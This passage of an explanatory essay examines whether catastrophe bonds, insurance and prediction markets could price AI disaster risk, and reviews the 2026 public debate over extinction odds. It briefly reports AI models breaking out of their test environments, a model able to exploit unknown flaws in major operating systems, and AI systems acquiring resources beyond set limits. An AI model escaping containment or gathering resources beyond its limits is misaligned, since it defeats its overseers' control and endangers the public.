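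Estimates for rare disasters are much harder to check. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance had about a 25% chance of happening at least once in the 29 years since the market began, and one with a 2% yearly chance had about a 44% chance, so whether the disaster happened is weak evidence about which estimate was right. Pooling many bonds helps less than their number suggests, because a large share of them depend on the same few storms.

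### The pandemic bonds of 2017

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries in a pandemic. The safer class was worth $225 million and the riskier class $95 million. The bonds were due to expire on 15 July 2020 (World Economic Forum, 2020). VICE's *The World Bank Sold Bonds to Help Poor Countries Contain Pandemics* (2020) reports that they paid as much as 11% a year, while ImpactAlpha's *Amid wave of COVID relief bonds* gives yields as high as 14%. The higher figure may include the safe interest rate.

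For a coronavirus, the trigger required a 12-week wait, a minimum number of deaths in at least two eligible countries, and exponential growth of the outbreak in those countries. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide decided whether these conditions were met.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 April | On the first possible date for a decision, AIR reports that the outbreak doesn't meet the conditions |
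| 16 April | With over 2 million cases and 130,000 deaths worldwide, only the growth condition remains unmet |
| 17 April | AIR rules that investors must pay |
| 15 May | Investors' money is due to reach the World Bank's pandemic fund |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the countries |

Investors lost all of the riskier class and a sixth of the safer one, $132.5 million in total. Other funds in the same programme added $63.3 million, bringing the payout to $195.8 million, the programme's maximum for a coronavirus, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020).

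Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told the Gulf Times before AIR's second ruling that even the largest possible payout would be "too expensive, too slow and too small". Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reported that the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had privately called the scheme "a dumb idea" and compared it to insuring a toaster. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* conceded that the bonds had also failed to pay for Ebola in 2019 and that the bank had shelved a second issue. But it argued for improving the format, since earthquake bonds for Peru and Mexico had worked.

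The criticism about speed is fair for bonds meant to stop outbreaks early, but the narrow trigger is the larger problem for someone who only wants a probability. Investors were pricing the chance that an outbreak would reach at least two eligible countries, that those countries would count enough deaths, and that it would still be growing after 12 weeks, rather than the chance of a terrible pandemic. Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* drew attention to the dependence on figures from the poorest countries, where an outbreak can look slow because few people are being tested. Even in the worst pandemic in a century, holders of the larger class kept five-sixths of their principal. An 11% coupon on such a bond is therefore very little help in estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic.

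### Cyber bonds

Bonds covering cyberattacks are the closest existing equivalent to a bond on AI disasters. Hacking resembles AI in that it changes quickly, people cause the harm deliberately, and one weakness can hurt thousands of companies at once. According to Artemis, the market for cyber bonds sold to large institutions grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later. That is still only about 2% of all catastrophe bonds.

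The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists early deals that cover all three main kinds of trigger. Beazley and Chubb sold bonds that pay according to their own losses, and Swiss Re sold one that depends on losses across the industry. Hannover Re's $13.75 million bond pays if a major US cloud provider has a long enough regional outage. That trigger is simple to verify, but a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, which hit customers' own computers, could do billions of dollars of damage without setting it off.

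With an indemnity trigger, nobody has to establish whether AI caused the loss, which has been a problem for many contracts on AI harm. If an AI system hacks Beazley's customers and the claims are large enough, Beazley should be able to collect without proving whether the attacker was a person, a machine or both, provided its policies cover the attack. So the price of a cyber bond already includes some AI risk, but nobody can separate it from the other risks in the price.

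That matters because AI systems have become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The investment manager Man Group thinks existing cyber bonds can withstand the turbulence from Mythos, according to *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026). It may be right, since many of these bonds pay out only after very large losses. That would also make their prices insensitive to a steady rise in smaller AI attacks.

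Cyber spreads are a further reason for caution. They fell sharply from 2024 to Beazley's 2026 series, even though modelled risk rose from 1.15% to 1.39%. A source quoted by Artemis attributes the fall to an eroding "innovation premium", the extra that insurers paid because the product was new. The first AI bonds would presumably carry such a premium too, so their spreads could fall for years simply because investors were getting used to them.

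### Insurers back away from AI

Most insurance against harm from AI is still unintentional. Older cyber, professional and general liability policies may pay for AI failures because nobody thought to exclude them, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call "silent coverage" in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers haven't charged separately for this risk, so it has no visible price.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AI exclusions were spreading through insurers' general and professional liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) observes that AI now helps to write marketing material and screen job applicants. A broadly worded exclusion might therefore rule out fairly ordinary claims.

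Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, though Trout and colleagues describe the terms as early and inconsistent. They think companies could buy billions of dollars of such cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market.) But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model, because three suppliers account for over 80% of business use and one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The exclusion is sensible for an insurer, but it means the price of an ordinary AI policy would not include the risk of the failures most likely to become a catastrophe.

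Model developers themselves struggle to find insurance. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, although another source said the figure was much lower. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

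An insurer's refusal to cover a catastrophe is weak evidence that the catastrophe is likely. The insurer may think that the chance is high, that nobody can estimate it, or that the loss is very unlikely but large enough to bankrupt it.

### A bond for AI disasters

The most detailed proposal for an AI catastrophe bond is AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). AI developers would sponsor the bonds, and hedge funds and specialist insurance funds would buy them. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent safety index, so a careless company would pay more. A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of cover as a condition of their licence.

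The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a spread of 10–14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350–500 million of collateral. The proposal suggests the market might later reach $3–5 billion.

It considers three triggers and thinks early bonds might combine them.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
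|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Establishes who was responsible | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit | Fast | The event might happen without harm, or harm without the event |
| AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | No need to decide which company was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones, and somebody still has to decide which losses AI caused |

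Trout and colleagues doubt that investors would discover a price for the risk through the bonds alone. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, and somebody must still do the expensive work of measuring the risk. Hurricane bonds have less of this problem because an insurer has no private knowledge of next year's weather and can't cause a storm by skimping on safety.

If investors accept a spread of 12%, the expected loss could be 4%, 2% or 1%, making the ratio of spread to expected loss three, six or 12. Experience with hurricanes and cyberattacks suggests that all three ratios are possible, or nearly so. The ratio should also be higher for AI than for hurricanes with the same expected loss, because a disaster bad enough to trigger the bond would probably also make AI shares fall sharply, and investors would lose on both. The proposal suggests that they could protect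 themselves by betting against technology shares, but the cost of doing so would raise the spread.

It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. This inference seems too strong, because investors might equally stay away from an untested trigger they didn't understand.

Comparisons between developers would be more useful. If two bonds had the same trigger, size and term, but one developer paid 14% and the other 10%, investors would probably consider the first one riskier, and most of the general premium would cancel out. This requires standard terms. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026), a rival proposal, lets each bond define its own payout event, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might misbehave. But a difference in price between two such bonds might reflect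 only a difference in wording.

Compulsory cover would at least ensure that there was a price to look at. A developer required to renew its bond every few years would have to keep paying investors to study the risk, whereas an exchange has little reason to pay anyone to trade a disaster contract. (Bonds on data centres, which some fund managers expect to see soon, wouldn't serve the purpose, because they would mainly cover damage to the buildings.)

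### Losses above the limit

Investors in a catastrophe bond can't lose more than their principal. A $500 million bond therefore pays the same after $1 billion of damage as after $1 trillion, and its price can't show which loss investors consider more likely.

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of an AI accident that does $1 billion of damage and a separate 0.1% chance of one that does $1 trillion, and that either would use up the bond's entire principal.

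| Yearly chance of the $1 trillion accident | Expected loss on the bond | Expected damage to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1%, or $10.5 million | $1.02 billion |
| 0.2% | 2.2%, or $11 million | $2.02 billion |

If the worst accident becomes twice as likely, society's expected damage nearly doubles, but the bond's expected loss rises by only about 5%. No one would notice such a small rise in a market where the ratio of spread to expected loss fell by a quarter in one year.

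A much larger bond would help, but only up to a point, because all the catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 would not together have covered $100 billion of damage. Whether an event causes that much damage also depends on which losses are counted. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers, and insurers added to the harm by withdrawing cover. The attacks would pass the $100 billion threshold used in several surveys about AI only if these indirect losses were included.

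Developers also have little reason to buy enough cover. A company with $50 billion of assets that does $1 trillion of damage can pay its victims at most 5% of their losses, and its owners are ruined whether or not the rest is paid. Insurance for the other $950 billion would protect the victims and the taxpayer, not the company, so the company won't buy it voluntarily.

In the American nuclear industry, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, perhaps with developers jointly owning an insurer that covers the middle layer. Developers would know the risks better than outside investors, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But a committee would set the insurer's charges, and the government's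 layer would have no market price. Officials could set a fee for that layer by surveying experts, but the experts would again be estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

A change in liability law might bring some of the missing risk into the price. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's coauthors, wants courts to award extra damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe that could have followed. If an AI system did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the developer would owe about $1 billion more. It could probably pay that and would want insurance against it, so premiums would start to reflect the worst outcomes. But the court would first have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, deciding, for example, whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

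## The public argument over extinction odds in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

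Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade" (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Millions of people who had never heard of p(doom) were soon arguing about it. The episode is therefore a useful test of whether such numbers help public debate.

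### What the number added

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action within three days. They suggested a special session, a select committee and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). He and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

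Republican leaders in Congress showed little urgency, and a Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop" (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). President Trump said his priority was staying ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Days later he called AI risks a "hoax" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

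It is hard to say how much of this was due to the 10%, but the identity of the messengers probably mattered more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", but in that reply a senior insider endorsed the warning as well as giving a number. The politicians quoted by Solender, Fortune and The Next Web mentioned who was giving the warning, or the AI models that had broken out of their test environments that summer, but not the figure. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but still supported a select committee.

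### Ten per cent of what, and by when

Hubinger's estimate also changed as people repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left "more than" out of the headline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030 and joked that humanity's odds of lasting until then were almost 90%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then also gave the deadline as 2030. The 2030 date may come from confusing Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade".

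A steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. If the steady risk is instead high enough to reach 10% by the end of 2030, it adds up to about 22% over the ten years.

Reporters mostly presented Hubinger's figure alongside other people's personal estimates, which were often of something else. The table's figures come from Axios, including *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and from Wright (2026), *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*.

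| Person | Estimate | Event, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hubinger, some years earlier | About 80% | "Existential risk from AI" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 5–50% | p(doom) |
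| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | p(doom) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) |

Only the first row has a deadline. Hubinger's two figures could be consistent, because "existential risk" can include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and the older estimate could cover any length of time. A reader could learn from the whole list that many insiders are worried, but not how much they disagree.

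Other kinds of number rarely appeared. Shendruk reported the 2022 forecasting tournament, mainly to show how widely its answers varied. Axios's explainer on how AI could kill everyone included a chart of the Delphi study's results, the highest of which was 21.5%. In that study, a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, but readers could easily have taken the figure for a chance of extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quoted AI models' forecasts from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

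None of these articles quoted a market price on AI catastrophe, although Manifold had a market on AI wiping out humanity with hundreds of traders. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported a market price about AI, but it concerned share prices. The article argued that the figure "carries weight because it reflects actual dollars at risk", but didn't say how many dollars or how the market would decide whether a bubble had burst. So journalists are willing to treat a price as more authoritative than a pundit's guess, and may do so without checking whether the market is reliable.

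### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Shendruk's description of p(doom) sums up the most common objection. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team will assume it is an expert estimate, though no established field has a record of predicting extinction. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

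The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made the argument in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. A car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to AI killing everyone. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

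Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on a squared-error score.

These figures apply when the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough on either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, where their answers differ. A tournament made up entirely of rare events could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually overestimates their probability. It still wouldn't show who was right about AI, because skill at forecasting floods and coups may not carry over to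 forecasting AI.

The claim that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates is less convincing. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, which is supposed to push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10%. They can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 3.7%, well above the middle value. But they should also be willing to bet at 3.7%, so it is a fair statement of what they believe. Selection is a better reason to suspect inflation. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among those who work on safety.

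Some critics question the motives behind the numbers. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Wright suspects that companies use talk of doom to make their technology look powerful and inevitable. That doesn't explain Coxon well, since he left two months before he would have received his shares. An Anthropic researcher, Drake Thomas, insisted that staff were simply scared. Even if he is right, the companies could still have a reason to welcome the attention, and the staff's estimates could still be wrong.

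Harford asks what anyone would do with the number even if it were accurate. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that people might want laptops instead of mainframes. Likewise, a government that knew AI had exactly a 5% chance of causing extinction still wouldn't know whether to spend money on preventing engineered plagues or on controlling AI systems.

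### Guesses that people already act on

Investors and governments often act on probabilities that nobody can derive from past frequencies. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if it survives the year and nothing if it goes bankrupt. Investors who see a 10% chance of bankruptcy will pay about $90 (ignoring interest and any premium for risk). The 10% comes from many people's guesses about the company's products, debts and managers, and nobody can check it by rerunning the year a thousand times. Lenders and suppliers still take the share price seriously. On this view, the trouble with p(doom) is that society has no similar process for combining guesses about AI into a number that officials can use.

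Comparing p(doom) to investors' estimates of bankruptcy risk shows that a subjective probability can be useful, but not that any particular p(doom) is. This is because investors have seen many other companies fail, and those who misjudge a bankruptcy lose money and usually find out within a few years.

People who refuse to use a number still have to decide whether to act. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $10 trillion and halve the chance of extinction. If each death is valued at $10 million, the pause is worth its cost when the chance of extinction is above about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,100. Hubinger's figure is over 400 times that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022 is about 16 times it. On these assumptions, the pause is worth its cost if the true figure is 1% or 10%, but not if it is 0.01%. Forecasters have the least evidence on whether the figure is closer to 1%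 or 0.01%.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard such calculations as dangerous because a made-up 1% can appear to justify drastic measures. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. A commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The commenter seems right, though the argument doesn't favour a pause either.

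### Objections that a market would meet

A market would answer some of these complaints, depending on whether its contract was about extinction or a smaller disaster.

| Objection to p(doom) | Contract on extinction | Contract on a smaller AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People mean different things by "doom" | Met by written rules | Mostly met, though traders may dispute the cause |
| Careless answers cost nothing | Not met, because nobody can collect on "yes" | Met if enough money is at stake |
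| Nobody can check the forecasts | Not met | Met, but slowly if disasters are rare |
| There are no similar past cases | Not met | Not met at first, but cases may accumulate |
| The number comes without reasons | Not met | Not met |

A minister who restricts AI because a contract rose to 10 cents has even less to tell the public than one who relied on Hubinger, because traders have no duty to explain themselves, whereas Hubinger can at least explain what worries him.

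Another problem with both surveys and markets is that a forecast of AI catastrophe includes whatever the forecaster expects governments and companies to do about it. A second commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined a large asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of it destroying humanity would be about zero, but concluding that there was no need to deflect it would be a terrible mistake. Policymakers need estimates of the risk with and without a particular measure, and a single price doesn't provide both.

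### What published odds do to opinion

The events of September are poor evidence about how people respond to a probability, because the public saw the number, the resignation and the summer's accidents all at once. But they show how differently people can read the same figure. Axios explained that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. To outsiders, it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

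Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) lists the CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British government analysts among those who have tried small internal prediction markets. These trials show that officials were curious about the markets, but not that a market price ever changed a decision.

Publishing odds could also change the risk itself. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought public attention had already changed it. If Congress passes a good law because it is frightened by Hubinger's 10% estimate, the risk may fall below 10%, and critics could then call the estimate alarmist.

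An editor's choice of question could matter at least as much as the number. Two newspapers could report the institute's 2026 expert survey, with its 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050 and 62% for a smaller AI disaster, on the same morning under these headlines:

- "Experts see 98% chance of avoiding AI catastrophe"
- "Major AI disaster more likely than not, say experts"

Both are accurate, but someone who read only one wouldn't know how bad the event has to be. It would take one more sentence to say that experts expect a serious AI accident by 2050 but think one that kills a tenth of humanity is about 30 times less likely.

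None of this evidence concerns how people react to a market price on AI catastrophe, but a fairly cheap experiment could test that. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the 2% figure, the 62% figure, both, or a market price with its trading volume, and ask everyone whether they support a specific safety law. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between any two groups. Showing some people the same price without the trading volume would test whether people trust a figure simply because it comes from a market.
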